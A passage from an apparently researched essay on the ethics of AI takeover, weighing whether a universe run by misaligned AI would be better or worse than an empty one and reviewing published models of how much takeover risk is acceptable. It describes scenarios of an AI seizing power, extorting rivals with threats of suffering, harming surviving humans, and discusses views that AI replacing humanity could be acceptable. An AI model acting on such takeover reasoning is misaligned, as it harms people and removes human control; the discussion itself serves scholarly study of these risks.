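A reader of Christiano's essay on unaligned AI drew a related distinction between directly good successors, which would do good things with our part of the universe, and indirectly good ones. An indirectly good successor might do nothing good here, but because people handed it control, an aligned AI would get control somewhere else. Christiano was weakly inclined to care more about the indirect kind, though he found the distinction muddled. The simulated civilizations in his planet-swapping scheme could be indirectly good successors, but people would have to select them for their willingness to return the favor. An AI that seizes power hasn't been selected this way, so indirectly good successors are more likely to add to A than to M.

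### Threats and competition

Wei Dai, who has written extensively on decision theory, thinks a misaligned AI's influence on other universes could do more harm than good. Some of those universes may contain AIs that an outsider could manipulate or take over by acausal means, perhaps by persuading them that they are in a simulation it runs. A misaligned AI would compete for control of these AIs with civilizations that have better values. Dai also argues that our universe may be so small compared with everything else that most of the good or harm our successors do will lie outside it. If so, the harm the AI does elsewhere could far outweigh any good that trade does here.

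Greenblatt answered that a small universe also gives its owner little to trade or threaten with, so smallness alone doesn't make outside influence more important. He still thinks it reasonably likely that most of the value at stake comes from acausal trade, but his reason is that civilizations disagree about which universes matter. He doubts that extortion would capture more than 5% of the resources people care about, and guesses that the gains from trade are worth about 10% of our universe. He says he is wildly uncertain about both numbers.

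Greenblatt and Dai also disagree about commitment races, in which agents hurry to bind themselves to tough demands before anyone else does. If two agents commit to incompatible demands, both may carry out threats that help nobody. Greenblatt is fairly optimistic, because carrying out a threat wastes resources and there may be a simple way to avoid the race. An agent could resolve that once it understands the best policy, it will act as though it had followed that policy from the start. He thinks this probably works, but Dai is less hopeful. Any surviving humans could become hostages in such a conflict. Greenblatt mentions in his notes that an AI might harm them as a threat, or because another agent paid it to, and that the result would probably be worse than death.

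Suppose the AI's own aims are worth 0.05 and trade adds another 0.05, with A at 1. Then M is 0.1, and p* is 56% if R is 0.5. If R is zero, building is the better bet at any risk. Suppose instead that Dai is right. The misaligned future loses the 0.05 from trade, and influence elsewhere subtracts 1 from it and adds 1 to the good AI future, so A becomes 2 and M becomes −0.95. If restraint has no influence elsewhere, p* is 51% when R is 0.5 and 68% when R is zero. With ten times as much influence, the thresholds are 50% and 53%, because the fate of our own universe makes less difference to the decision when other universes matter more.

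Nobody has tested the premises that Dai and Greenblatt disagree about. Experiments on AI systems might show whether they will accept a small loss to spare weaker agents, or whether they reason in the way acausal trade requires, but such experiments could not show how many other civilizations exist, what they want, or whether superintelligences can predict one another well enough to bargain. Someone who finds this too speculative can leave other universes out of the calculation, but would then have to drop both the harm Dai fears and half of Greenblatt's value for M.

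## The argument that it would be worse than an empty universe

On the total view, M is negative only if the bad outweighs the good over the whole future, so a universe settled by misaligned AI could contain far more suffering than Earth ever has and still be better than an empty one. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, use a simple calculus in which a mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy one as −1 and a life that never happens as 0. If one settler in a thousand suffered terribly and the rest were happy, the total would be well above zero, even though there would be far more suffering than in all of Earth's history.

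The AI wouldn't have to be cruel to make the universe worse than an empty one. In most scenarios people have described, the AI creates suffering because the suffering is useful for something else, and nobody with any power cares.

### Workers that feel pain

An AI that settles galaxies needs workers, such as robots that build factories on unfamiliar planets. Sotala and Gloor point out that pain evolved because it guides behavior, and that it may be the simplest way to do so, since evolution produced it. An AI looking for an efficient way to control its workers might also use pain. People have some empathy for those who work for them, but empathy evolved under conditions that an all-powerful AI wouldn't face. It could build enormous numbers of workers that suffer whenever something goes wrong, and have no reason to change the design.

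The workers might have no pleasures to make up for this. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear prompts escape, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build up skills and friendships over time. An AI that supplies everything its workers need and wants to stay in control of them may have reason to keep them from building up resources of their own, so it might give them negative emotions without positive ones.

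This applies a theory about animals to a very different case. An AI could perhaps control its workers without giving them any feelings, or with what the philosopher David Pearce calls "gradients of bliss", where a worker moves from pleasant states toward more pleasant ones. Nobody knows whether these designs would work as efficiently as pain.

Even if the workers suffer, there may be few of them. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, thinks robots that avoid danger roughly as animals do would plausibly feel something like stress or fear. But once a paperclip factory is running, it could consist of simple machines repeating fixed steps, with no predators or hunger and few accidents. Only a few intelligent supervisors would have to cope with anything new. The exception is an AI whose goal takes constant thought, such as proving theorems, because it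 would keep most of its matter computing forever.

The number also depends on what it takes to suffer. If very simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI will run vast numbers of them without noticing that they suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of model of oneself, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested, it will be much rarer.

### Simulations run for research

A superintelligence might simulate the evolution of life on many planets to learn what kinds of alien civilization it is likely to meet. If the simulations are detailed enough, the animals in them may be conscious, and they will starve and eat each other as animals do on Earth. The AI might also simulate people to study their psychology, and delete them afterwards. Bostrom calls such treatment of simulated minds "mind crime".

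Tomasik thinks the AI might need to simulate things in great detail, because some complicated systems may have no shortcut that predicts what they will do. But simulating a planet atom by atom seems to require a computer at least as big as the planet, so an AI with a billion planets' worth of computers could run at most about a billion such simulations. It would probably simulate the rocks and weather crudely and save the detail for whatever mattered most to the result, which unfortunately might be the living things.

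Research, unlike factory work, can be finished. An AI that simulates aliens only to plan its defenses will stop when more simulations no longer improve the plan. Tomasik expects an AI to devote at least a few planets' worth of computing power to science and strategy. That much computing power could hold more suffering than Earth ever has, but a few planets are a tiny part of 20 billion galaxies.

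### Threats between powerful agents

In a conflict, an agent might create suffering on purpose. Suppose two superintelligences control neighboring galaxies, and one of them cares about suffering. The other can demand territory from it and threaten to create trillions of minds in agony if it refuses. Nobody suffers if the victim gives in, but if it refuses, the threatener may carry out the threat, either because it has committed itself to doing so or because it wants its next threat to be believed.

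Extortion through threats of suffering can't happen if a single AI controls everything and has no neighbors, except through the acausal threats that Dai and Greenblatt disagree about. It also requires a victim that cares about suffering, so nobody would try it on a paperclip maximizer, though they might threaten to melt its paperclips. Sotala and Gloor discuss giving an AI a simple fallback goal that would take over if its main goal failed a safety check. They warn against making that goal the reduction of suffering, because rival AIs would then have a reason to create suffering.

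*The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis 2022) counts threats among the reasons to expect a bad future, but notes that agents might commit in advance to ignoring them, and that a successful threat rarely has to be carried out. Threats still deserve more attention than their probability alone would suggest, because someone making a threat wants the suffering to be as bad as possible, whereas a worker's pain only has to be bad enough to make it do its job.

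### Goals that are almost right

Suppose the AI's makers nearly succeed. They teach it most of what people value, including the wish for a universe full of people, but they make a mistake, and the AI takes control before anyone can correct it. Tomasik imagines an AI that tries to create huge numbers of happy simulated humans but leaves out detail to save computing power. The simulated people aren't quite like real ones, and they develop mental disorders or go mad in their strange surroundings. Sotala and Gloor worry that an AI might learn the wrong lessons from history. In Victorian London, some people opposed anesthesia in childbirth because they thought it caused improper dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to propriety might preserve a great deal of pain.

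The most extreme error is a reversed sign. An AI built to make the world score as high as possible on a complete description of human values would instead make it score as low as possible. People make similar mistakes in ordinary life. In 2016, an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to call a hackers' email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and the hackers got into the chairman's account, whereas typing gibberish would have done no harm.

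An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has little reason to create minds like ours, so it is unlikely to produce either happiness or suffering on a galactic scale. To create good lives on that scale, or bad ones by mistake, an AI has to understand what a life is and aim to create a great many of them. As an AI's goals get closer to human values, the best and worst things it might plausibly do both become more extreme. Tomasik suspects that the risk of this kind of disaster is highest when safety research is good enough to get the goals roughly right but not good enough to keep people in control.

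That result is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes, as Barnett does, that AIs will pick up human ideas from their training data. An AI that absorbed human ideas and then seized power would be more likely than a squiggle-maker to create a wonderful universe, but also more likely to create a terrible one.

Tomasik illustrates the danger of a reversed sign with a rough calculation. Suppose that by default the universe would contain a millionth of the suffering it could possibly hold. Successfully teaching an AI to prevent suffering removes that millionth at most, but if the sign flips, the AI creates all the suffering it can. Teaching it is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a flip is below about one in a million. Teaching an AI to maximize happiness is a much better bet. If happiness is rare by default, a flipped sign can't destroy much of it, while success can create an enormous amount.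 Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and doesn't conclude that people should stop caring about suffering. Yudkowsky's more practical suggestion is never to give an AI a complete description of human values, so that no small error could turn it into a description of hell.

### A rogue AI and a human-inspired one

Tomasik, who cares mainly about preventing suffering, has tried to compare how much of it would result from a rogue AI and from an AI inspired by human values. The table groups his numbers, which are in arbitrary units and which he says he made up.

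| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and the AI's internal processes | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and research simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computers | | −15 |
| Wild animals, real and simulated | | −3 |
| Unforeseen ways to make the physical universe bigger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
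| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228 |

He expects people to do research more humanely than a rogue AI would. But human values are complicated and take a lot of computing to satisfy, whereas a finished paperclip needs none. People might also run huge numbers of simulations for fun, including violent games in which the monsters are conscious.

The totals are less than 10% apart because of the last two rows above them, which cover discoveries nobody can foresee. Without those rows, the rogue AI scores −110 and the human-inspired one −208. The rogue AI's total also depends on its goals. If it aimed to reduce something, such as cancer, it might try to shrink the physical universe. Tomasik suggests that this could change its −100 entry to +50, which would bring its total to −60. He says the comparison has "huge error bars", and elsewhere he puts a 52% probability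 on the opposite ranking.

The table leaves out happiness, so none of this shows that either future would be worse than an empty universe on the total view. Finding out whether M or A is negative would require a second table that measures happiness in the same units.

### Pain and pleasure per unit of computation

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman proposed a way to put happiness and suffering in the same units. He coined "hedonium", which EA Forum's *Hedonium* defines as the universe's resources arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and "dolorium", the equivalent for pain. He argued that we should expect the best hardware for pleasure to produce as many units per joule as the best hardware for pain. If so, the balance of happiness and suffering in a universe depends mostly on how much hedonium and dolorium somebody builds. Sotala and Gloor note that even a slight bias toward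 kindness could then make the total positive.

Knutsson (2017) objects that nobody has said what the units of pleasure and pain are. We couldn't say whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, for example, because we have no comparable units for them. One proposal is to count the smallest differences in pleasure or pain that someone can notice, but a machine designed to produce as many of those as possible might not be in especially terrible pain. Knutsson adds that hardware for pain might be easier to invent than hardware for pleasure, even if both run equally well. His main objection also applies to the claim that pain is *more* efficient.

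Some philosophers doubt that any pleasure is as good as the worst agony is bad. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes an Epicurean view that pleasure can go no higher than the complete absence of pain, so a perfectly contented person has nothing more to gain. Anthis thinks there is no natural unit of value, but says that when people imagine trading days of the most intense pleasure for days of the most intense pain, the pain tends to seem larger.

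Greenblatt guesses that, for the same amount of computing, the worst states are perhaps five times as bad as the best states are good, which he calls relatively balanced. At that ratio, an AI that devoted 1% of its resources to the worst states would have to devote 5% to the best ones to make up for it.

Another argument Shulman made in 2012 suggests that competition wouldn't stop anyone from creating the best states. He imagined two civilizations racing to settle the same galaxies. The Eudaimonians want to fill them with rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread. Although the Locusts spend no resources on happiness, the Eudaimonians can spread just as ruthlessly if they wait to create happy lives until there is nowhere left to go. Until then, their probes only have to carry some extra instructions, which Shulman estimated might slow them down by one part in a trillion. Over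 ten billion light-years, that would put them a hundredth of a light-year behind. In an endless universe even that slowdown would eventually matter, but in ours the expansion of space ends the race first.

A reader objected that the probes themselves might suffer, each feeling as if it were starving to death when it ran out of energy. Shulman replied that a probe is mostly fuel and machinery and has little room for computing. His argument is encouraging about the practicalities, but a probe could carry instructions to create misery as easily as instructions to create happiness, so the value of the galaxies would depend on what their owners wanted.

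The table combines Greenblatt's ratio with the invented economy used earlier, where the best possible universe is worth 100 units and A is about 10. A universe of the worst possible states is then worth −500 units.

| The AI's universe | M, if A = 1 | p* if R = 0 | p* if R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers use 1% of resources and have mildly bad lives | −0.001 | 99.9% | 50% |
| The same workers suffer as badly as possible | −0.5 | 67% | 33% |
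| A 1% chance that the AI fills the universe with the worst states | −0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| A 10% chance of the same | −5 | 17% | 8% |

Mild suffering among workers makes almost no difference. The worst states matter so much partly because A is far from the best possible future. If people used everything they had to create good lives, A would be ten times as large, and a 10% chance of the worst universe would bring M to only −0.5. The AI would also have to fill *everything* with misery. An AI that carried out a threat in one galaxy out of 20 billion would hardly change the result.

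### Views that give suffering priority

All of these numbers measure happiness and suffering on one scale. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Sotala and Gloor describe several of these views, which change the ratio of worst to best states in different ways.

Some people count suffering more heavily. Someone who starts from Greenblatt's ratio but thinks suffering matters 20 times as much as he does gets a ratio of 100 to 1, so the AI would have to devote 100 times as much to the best states as to the worst for the good to offset the bad. Others think that making existing people happier is good but that creating new happy people adds nothing, while creating a galaxy full of miserable people would be a catastrophe. Others hold that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, so the ratio is infinite.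 On the Epicurean view, the best possible universe is no better than an empty one.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who defended views of this kind in 2021, relies on a case that philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. It compares a world of very happy people, where no one suffers, with a second world where an even larger number of people live in constant agony and everyone else has a life barely worth living. On the total view, the second world is better if it contains enough of the barely good lives. DiGiovanni finds this very hard to believe.

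Giving suffering extra weight doesn't solve the problem. If it counts a hundred times as much, a hundred times as many barely good lives will outweigh it again. To rule the case out, one has to say that some suffering is so bad that no amount of mild pleasure, or of happiness of any kind, can outweigh it. But then one tortured child could make it wrong to create a galaxy of flourishing people, and a small chance of one tortured child might do the same.

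Critics of suffering-focused ethics say that people have this intuition only because they can't imagine how much happiness a galaxy could hold. DiGiovanni replies that people are biased in the other direction too. He argues that evolution favored creatures that found life worth living whether or not it was, and that many of the pleasures that seem to justify pain are valuable mainly because they relieve or distract from other pain. He also cites a proof by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that several very plausible principles about populations can't all be true. Every view therefore has to reject at least one of them, so it seems unwise to be very confident in any view.

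### Whether human expansion would be good

The same reasoning applies to a universe settled by people. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued that such a universe would probably be good. They first imagined today's world, including its farm animals and wildlife, spread across space. In their model, that future is good if an animal matters in proportion to its number of neurons, but bad if it matters in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small animals more relative weight.

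Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument is about what future people will want, which could match what we would want after careful reflection, be unrelated to it, or be its exact opposite. They think the first two are both likely but the third is rare, because very few possible preferences are the exact reverse of those we would have. Future people may still cause suffering as a side effect, as factory farms do now, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz, like Greenblatt, think the good lives that people create on purpose could well outweigh it.

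DiGiovanni accepts that human survival is probably good in expectation if happiness and suffering have similar weight. He disagrees with Brauner and Grosse-Holz about that premise. If no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, human survival could be bad even if future people create far more happiness than suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that the strongest suffering-focused views make human expansion look bad, at least if the universe would otherwise be empty.

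They also disagree about some facts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz made a rough estimate of whether people would relieve more suffering in the universe than they caused, and assumed that people would devote 40 times as many resources to goals we would endorse as to the opposite. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio is ten at most, which reverses the result. He also argues that people who believe value is complex should be more pessimistic than they usually are. A good life may need many things at once, so a universe with only half of them might be worth little. But intense pain is very bad on its own, so a universe could be awful even if it had only half the ingredients of a bad life.

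This last argument is the most interesting because it doesn't require any special concern for suffering. It turns Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that M is about zero into a reason for thinking that M is negative. An AI whose values differ slightly from human values might lose nearly everything good about the future and keep everything bad about it. However, an AI that is indifferent to minds would produce little of what makes a life bad, except where pain was useful to it.

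Anthis listed the arguments on both sides, scored each by its strength and combined the scores in several ways. Human expansion came out as very bad about 30% of the time, slightly bad 40% of the time, slightly good 30% of the time, and almost never very good. The scores are one person's judgments, and Anthis advises readers to be very skeptical of them.

### What this means for restraint

If A and M are both negative and restraint would leave space empty, then restraint is better whatever the risk of takeover. On Tomasik's numbers for suffering, with no happiness counted to offset it, building superintelligence leads to −228 if people keep control and −210 if they don't. These values are so close that making AI safer would hardly help, and both are worse than an empty universe, which is worth zero.

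But permanent restraint doesn't guarantee an empty universe. If people spread from galaxy to galaxy without superintelligence, they would take their games, sadists and wild animals with them. If that future scored −250, building superintelligence would be better whatever the risk of takeover. If it scored −220, building would be better only if the chance of takeover were *above* about 44%. So for someone who thinks human expansion is bad, the case for restraint depends partly on whether giving up superintelligence would also keep people from settling space.

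The argument also depends on whether aliens would settle the same galaxies in our absence. If there is a 50% chance that they would, human settlement is the lesser evil if alien settlement would be more than twice as bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think alien settlement would probably be worse than ours, because aliens are less likely to share our values. DiGiovanni is not convinced that it would be so much worse, and points out that aliens who arrived later would reach fewer galaxies. He also argues strongly against anyone trying to bring about human extinction, because violence would discredit efforts to reduce suffering and people who disagree about values have good reasons to cooperate.

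The writer Magnus Vinding, who also gives priority to reducing suffering, objects in *Thoughts on AI pause* to the common assumption that human control is good and loss of control is bad. He thinks it is unclear which carries the greater risk of extreme suffering, and that preventing horrific human-controlled futures is about as urgent as preventing horrific AI-controlled ones. He doesn't oppose campaigning for a temporary pause in AI development, but he doubts that any realistic pause would clearly help, and would rather people worked directly on preventing the worst outcomes.

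On Tomasik's numbers, someone could favor permanent restraint and still care little about a pause. If a pause lowered the chance of takeover by ten percentage points, it would shift that probability from a future valued at −210 to one valued at −228. The expected loss would be 1.8 units, less than 1% of either figure. A pause spent learning how to avoid near misses and carried-out threats could be worth much more.

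The usual reply to this pessimism is that people would deliberately create good that far outweighs incidental suffering. Greenblatt argues similarly about misaligned AI. He sees no strong reason to expect extreme suffering in its universe, and expects mostly nothing of value, with some chance of something good. For A, the reply is strong unless one holds a suffering-focused view or expects a lot of deliberate cruelty. Sotala and Gloor imagine an aligned AI that gives everyone a galaxy and lets them do as they like with it. On Greenblatt's ratio, if 10% of the galaxies held the best possible lives, 2% would have to hold the worst possible lives to cancel out the good. Few people are that cruel, and the others could forbid such cruelty.

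The reply is weaker for M, because a misaligned AI may not create any good on purpose. Nothing would then outweigh its workers' suffering, and M would be below zero, though perhaps by no more than the −0.001 in the table above. M would be far below zero only if the AI created suffering deliberately, or filled a large part of the universe with minds and got them badly wrong.

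## Calculations and moral views that give the AI's universe no weight

Economists and philosophers have published calculations of how much risk from AI people should accept. The best-known ones set M to zero or leave it out. The maximum acceptable risk in them still ranges from about one in a million to 97%, so the disagreement comes from other assumptions.

### Growth against extinction

*The Economics of p(doom)* imagines a benevolent planner who cares about human consumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption, C, as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to stay alive, and give it the value

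u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where θ is the planner's aversion to risk. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C. The planner adds up this value over all future time, discounting it by between 0.2% and 5% a year. Without superintelligence, consumption grows by 1.75% a year forever. If an aligned AI runs the economy, it grows by between 5% and 40% a year. If the AI is misaligned, everyone dies at once and welfare is zero from then on. The tolerable risk is therefore 1 − R/A, which is the general formula for p* with M set to zero.

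The second column below gives their results for a 3% discount rate and 30% growth. The other columns show the thresholds for other values of M.

| Risk aversion, θ | M = 0 (as published) | M = half of A | M as bad as A is good | M ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 91% | 23% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 0.56% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.00115% | 0.0023% | 0.0006% | 0.0001% |

The paper's table and summary both give 0.28% for the middle row, but one passage gives 0.0028%, apparently by mistake. The paper's lowest figure is 0.000136%, for a very patient planner with θ = 2 and only 5% growth.

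The thresholds vary so much because θ determines how much good it does to make rich people richer. When θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so 30% growth is worth a large gamble. When θ is 1.5, welfare can never rise above 2, and someone who consumes 100 times the minimum already has 1.8. Growth can then add at most 0.2 to that person's welfare, while extinction would take away the 1.8. When θ is 0.7, the good future has infinite value at these growth rates, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain death. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which most studies of individual behavior support, but they warn that nobody knows whether such studies are a good guide to risks that everyone shares.

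The low thresholds also depend on how far people's starting consumption is above the minimum. The published figures match a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the minimum, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar a year. If it were 50 times the minimum, the 0.28% threshold would rise to about 9%, which is still low but about 30 times as high.

If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner with θ = 1.5 would accept it only if it came at least 196 years after the AI took over. A delay of 42 years would be enough for the planner with θ = 1.

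At a 3% discount rate, everything after the first 200 years has about 0.25% of the total weight. Other galaxies are millions of light-years away, so the planner ignores them whoever settles them. The AI's own welfare could still matter if the planner counted it, because an AI population growing by more than 3% a year would outpace the discounting for as long as the growth lasted.

The paper's equations show how much depends on giving the AI's preferences no weight. One equation describes an AI that wants paperclips, and it has the same form as the human planner's, with paperclips in place of human consumption. Anyone who counted the satisfaction of the AI's preferences equally, as Barnett suggests, would get the same total from both equations, so M would equal A and there would be no threshold.

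M can't be negative in this model because Growiec and Prettner assume that consumption never falls below the minimum, so being alive is never worse than being dead. Their broad definition of doom includes people surviving without any power, but the calculation treats every misaligned takeover as immediate death.

M also affects how much people should spend on safety. With θ = 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. That share falls to about 65% if the misaligned future is worth half as much as the good one, and rises to about 98% if its value is equally large but negative.

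### Forty years against 1,400

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of people who already exist count. Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence they have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured aging, they might keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, about 0.07% a year, and live for another 1,400 years. Suppose that launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone. It raises life expectancy if

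(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If people gained only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if their lives also became twice as good.

Many people would rather have 40 years for certain than a small chance of 1,400. Bostrom allows for this in later models by giving extra years diminishing value, with a curvature of 0.26 taken from health economics. In the simple model, this adjustment would lower the threshold only to about 93%.

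Bostrom and the economists both value extinction at zero, so their thresholds differ because of R, the value of restraint relative to the good AI future. Restraint is worth 40/1,400 of that future, or about 3%, on Bostrom's count, and 99.7% for the planner with θ = 1.5. That planner cares about humanity's consumption, which continues when individuals die, so a cure for aging has no special value.

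In the person-affecting calculation, M is the number of good years that existing people can expect after a takeover. Bostrom points out that the tolerable risk of misaligned superintelligence could be as high as 100%, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. If it killed half of all people, as Greenblatt guesses, and the rest lived for 1,400 years, M would be 700 years. That is far more than the ordinary 40 years, so there would be no threshold. If the survivors lived only those 40 years, M would be 20 years and the threshold about 99%. If the AI kept everyone alive for 1,400 years in lives as bad as the good ones would be good, M would be −1,400 years and the threshold 49%.

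Nothing else about the AI's universe affects the answer. The 97% would be the same whether the galaxies were full of blissful AIs or tortured ones, because none of those beings exist yet. Bostrom deliberately sets aside future generations, digital minds, aliens and trade between superintelligences.

M matters a lot, however, on the view that creating miserable beings is bad but creating happy ones adds nothing. Eight billion people living 1,400 years each would live about 10¹³ years in total. On Bostrom's earlier figures, computers around one star could run 10²⁵ simulated people. If all of them were miserable for a single year, that would outweigh all those human years almost a trillion times over. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of that after a takeover would cut the threshold from 97% to about 51%. Suffering in the good AI future would count the same way.

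The rest of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch. If the risk starts at 50% and safety research reduces it by 5% a year, launching after about nine years gives existing people the longest lives on average, even though the risk is still 32% then. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore suggests moving quickly until that system exists, and then perhaps pausing for a few months or years before using it fully.

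### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom told one critic that it would be highly misleading to read the simple model as concluding that a 97% risk is acceptable, because it shows only what would raise life expectancy under its assumptions. He also said in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He had planned a second analysis that included future generations, but according to an opening note in the paper's online version, it might never get done.

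The critic compared two bargains. In one, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives 1,400 years. In the other, 97% of people are certain to die and the rest live 1,400 years. The two have equal value in the model, yet most people would find the second monstrous. The critic argued that the first is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future people, since the survivors in the second could have children. Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. This moral difference may explain why the second bargain seems so much worse than the model implies, but it doesn't make the first any better.

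The critic's comparison also depends on M. If the AI that killed everyone went on to build a flourishing civilization, the first bargain would have future generations too, though not human ones. Someone who values them as much as human generations has no reason to prefer the second bargain for the sake of future generations.

The same critic suspected that applying the model again each year would lead to endless delay. If the recommended wait is three years today and average life expectancy is still 40 years next year, the recommended wait might again be three years. This seems mistaken, because safety research would have lowered the risk in the meantime and the wait would be a year shorter. Bostrom does worry about a related problem, that people may give the downsides of acting today much more weight than the same downsides later, and so put off the launch each time the date arrives.

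The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Full speed ahead!*, objecting that Bostrom chose to publish the analysis that favors speed and left the other analysis for a future that may never come. He also doubts that the model reflects what living people want. If someone asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he thinks they would more likely react with disbelief than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. People also care whether humanity continues, but Bostrom's discussion of concern for others covers only people now alive.

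Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, who at least asks the passengers, the companies building advanced AI have not asked the eight billion people they may be putting at risk. He accepts that nobody could get permission from all of them, because giving each person a veto would block almost any large project. He thinks the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum.

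This objection holds whatever M is. If a company gambles with people's lives without asking them, the AI's possible future happiness doesn't help those people.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, calls the highest risk of human extinction from AI that a person would accept their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because after 35 releases at 2% each, humanity would be more likely extinct than not. He doesn't give a figure of his own. His argument leaves out future generations, and so the AI's universe as well, because he thinks the danger to people alive now is reason enough to act.

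### Waiting for the risk to fall

Aaronson accepts a 2% risk partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) examines this trade-off over the long run. Suppose humanity has a probability λ of going extinct each year from causes such as engineered diseases or nuclear war. An aligned superintelligence would end these dangers, and a misaligned one would drive humanity extinct. The only aim is to make long-run survival as likely as possible. If people deploy superintelligence after t years, when the risk of misalignment has fallen to r(t), the chance of survival is

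e^(−λt) × (1 − r(t))

Waiting makes the second factor larger but the first one smaller. If the risk of misalignment shrinks at a rate k, the product is largest when that risk has fallen to

λ / (λ + k)

With λ at 0.1% a year and k at 10% a year, people should wait until the risk from AI is about 1%. If the other dangers never fade, people should eventually deploy however dangerous the AI remains, because waiting forever would mean certain extinction and deploying would give them some chance of survival.

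Binder points out that someone who cares mainly about their own survival will accept more risk. A government that fears nuclear war might face a λ of 1% a year, and would then deploy superintelligence at a risk of about 9%. If researchers published a safety technique that lowered the risk from 20% to 8%, that government might deploy at once, even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

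Binder treats all successful outcomes as equally good and leaves out suffering risks, though he says they would be easy to add. To add them, we can value survival at 1, extinction from other causes at 0 and a misaligned takeover at M. The risk at which people should deploy is then the original figure divided by 1 − M. The last column below assumes that the risk of misalignment starts at 50%.

| Value of M | Deploy when the risk falls to | Years of waiting |
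|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.9% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 32 |
| 0 | 1% | 39 |
| −1 | 0.5% | 46 |
| −10 | 0.09% | 63 |

M has a large effect on the acceptable risk but a smaller one on the wait, because the risk shrinks by the same proportion each year. Lowering M from 0 to −10 adds 24 years to the wait. If M is above about 0.99, there is no reason to wait.

If M is negative, it can also be right never to deploy superintelligence. Suppose M is −10 and safety research can never get the risk below 1 in 11, or about 9%. People should then never deploy, even though something else will eventually kill them, because an empty universe is better than that gamble.

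### The dying and the absence afterwards

All these calculations count human extinction as a loss, but they differ on what people would lose. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be bad for no humans to exist afterwards, apart from the killing itself.

On the philosopher Jan Narveson's view, there would be nothing bad about everyone freely deciding not to have children, even if humanity died out as a result. A superintelligence that persuaded people to do this by honest argument would harm nobody, but one that killed everyone with a plague would cause the worst possible catastrophe, because no other could have more victims. On this view, all of the harm is in the killing, and nothing the AI later did with the galaxies would make up for it.

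Others think the absence is the larger part of the loss. Derek Parfit argued that the difference between losing 99% of humanity and losing all of it is much greater than the difference between peace and losing 99%, because total extinction also ends everything people might have gone on to achieve. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick said that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

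This second view is the one that lets an AI civilization offset the killing. If extinction is so bad because the future would have contained so much good, much less is lost when AIs create the same good. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* traces the usual case for delay to *Astronomical Waste*. That case gives enormous weight to the loss of all future human generations. Concern for total welfare doesn't justify that weight by itself, as Barnett argues and as the title of *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* suggests.

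This problem is easy to miss when "humanity" or "human" is defined broadly. Bostrom has defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. On either definition, an AI could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction. Two people who agree that human extinction must never happen may therefore disagree about whether an AI should replace us.

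### Views that require humans to survive

Some people think human extinction would be bad for reasons other than its effect on total welfare. They say that humans may be the only beings in the universe that can act for moral reasons, or that extinction would leave projects such as a complete science unfinished. An AI could make up for the first loss if it were a moral agent, and for the second if it wanted to finish the science.

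Other losses would be harder for an AI to replace. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks that valuing something involves wanting it to last, and lists things that would disappear with us, such as singing, dancing, close friendships, family celebrations and jokes. Günther Anders, who wrote about nuclear war, described extinction as a second death for everyone who had already died, because nobody would be left to remember them. An AI might keep perfect records of all this, but keeping records wouldn't carry it on.

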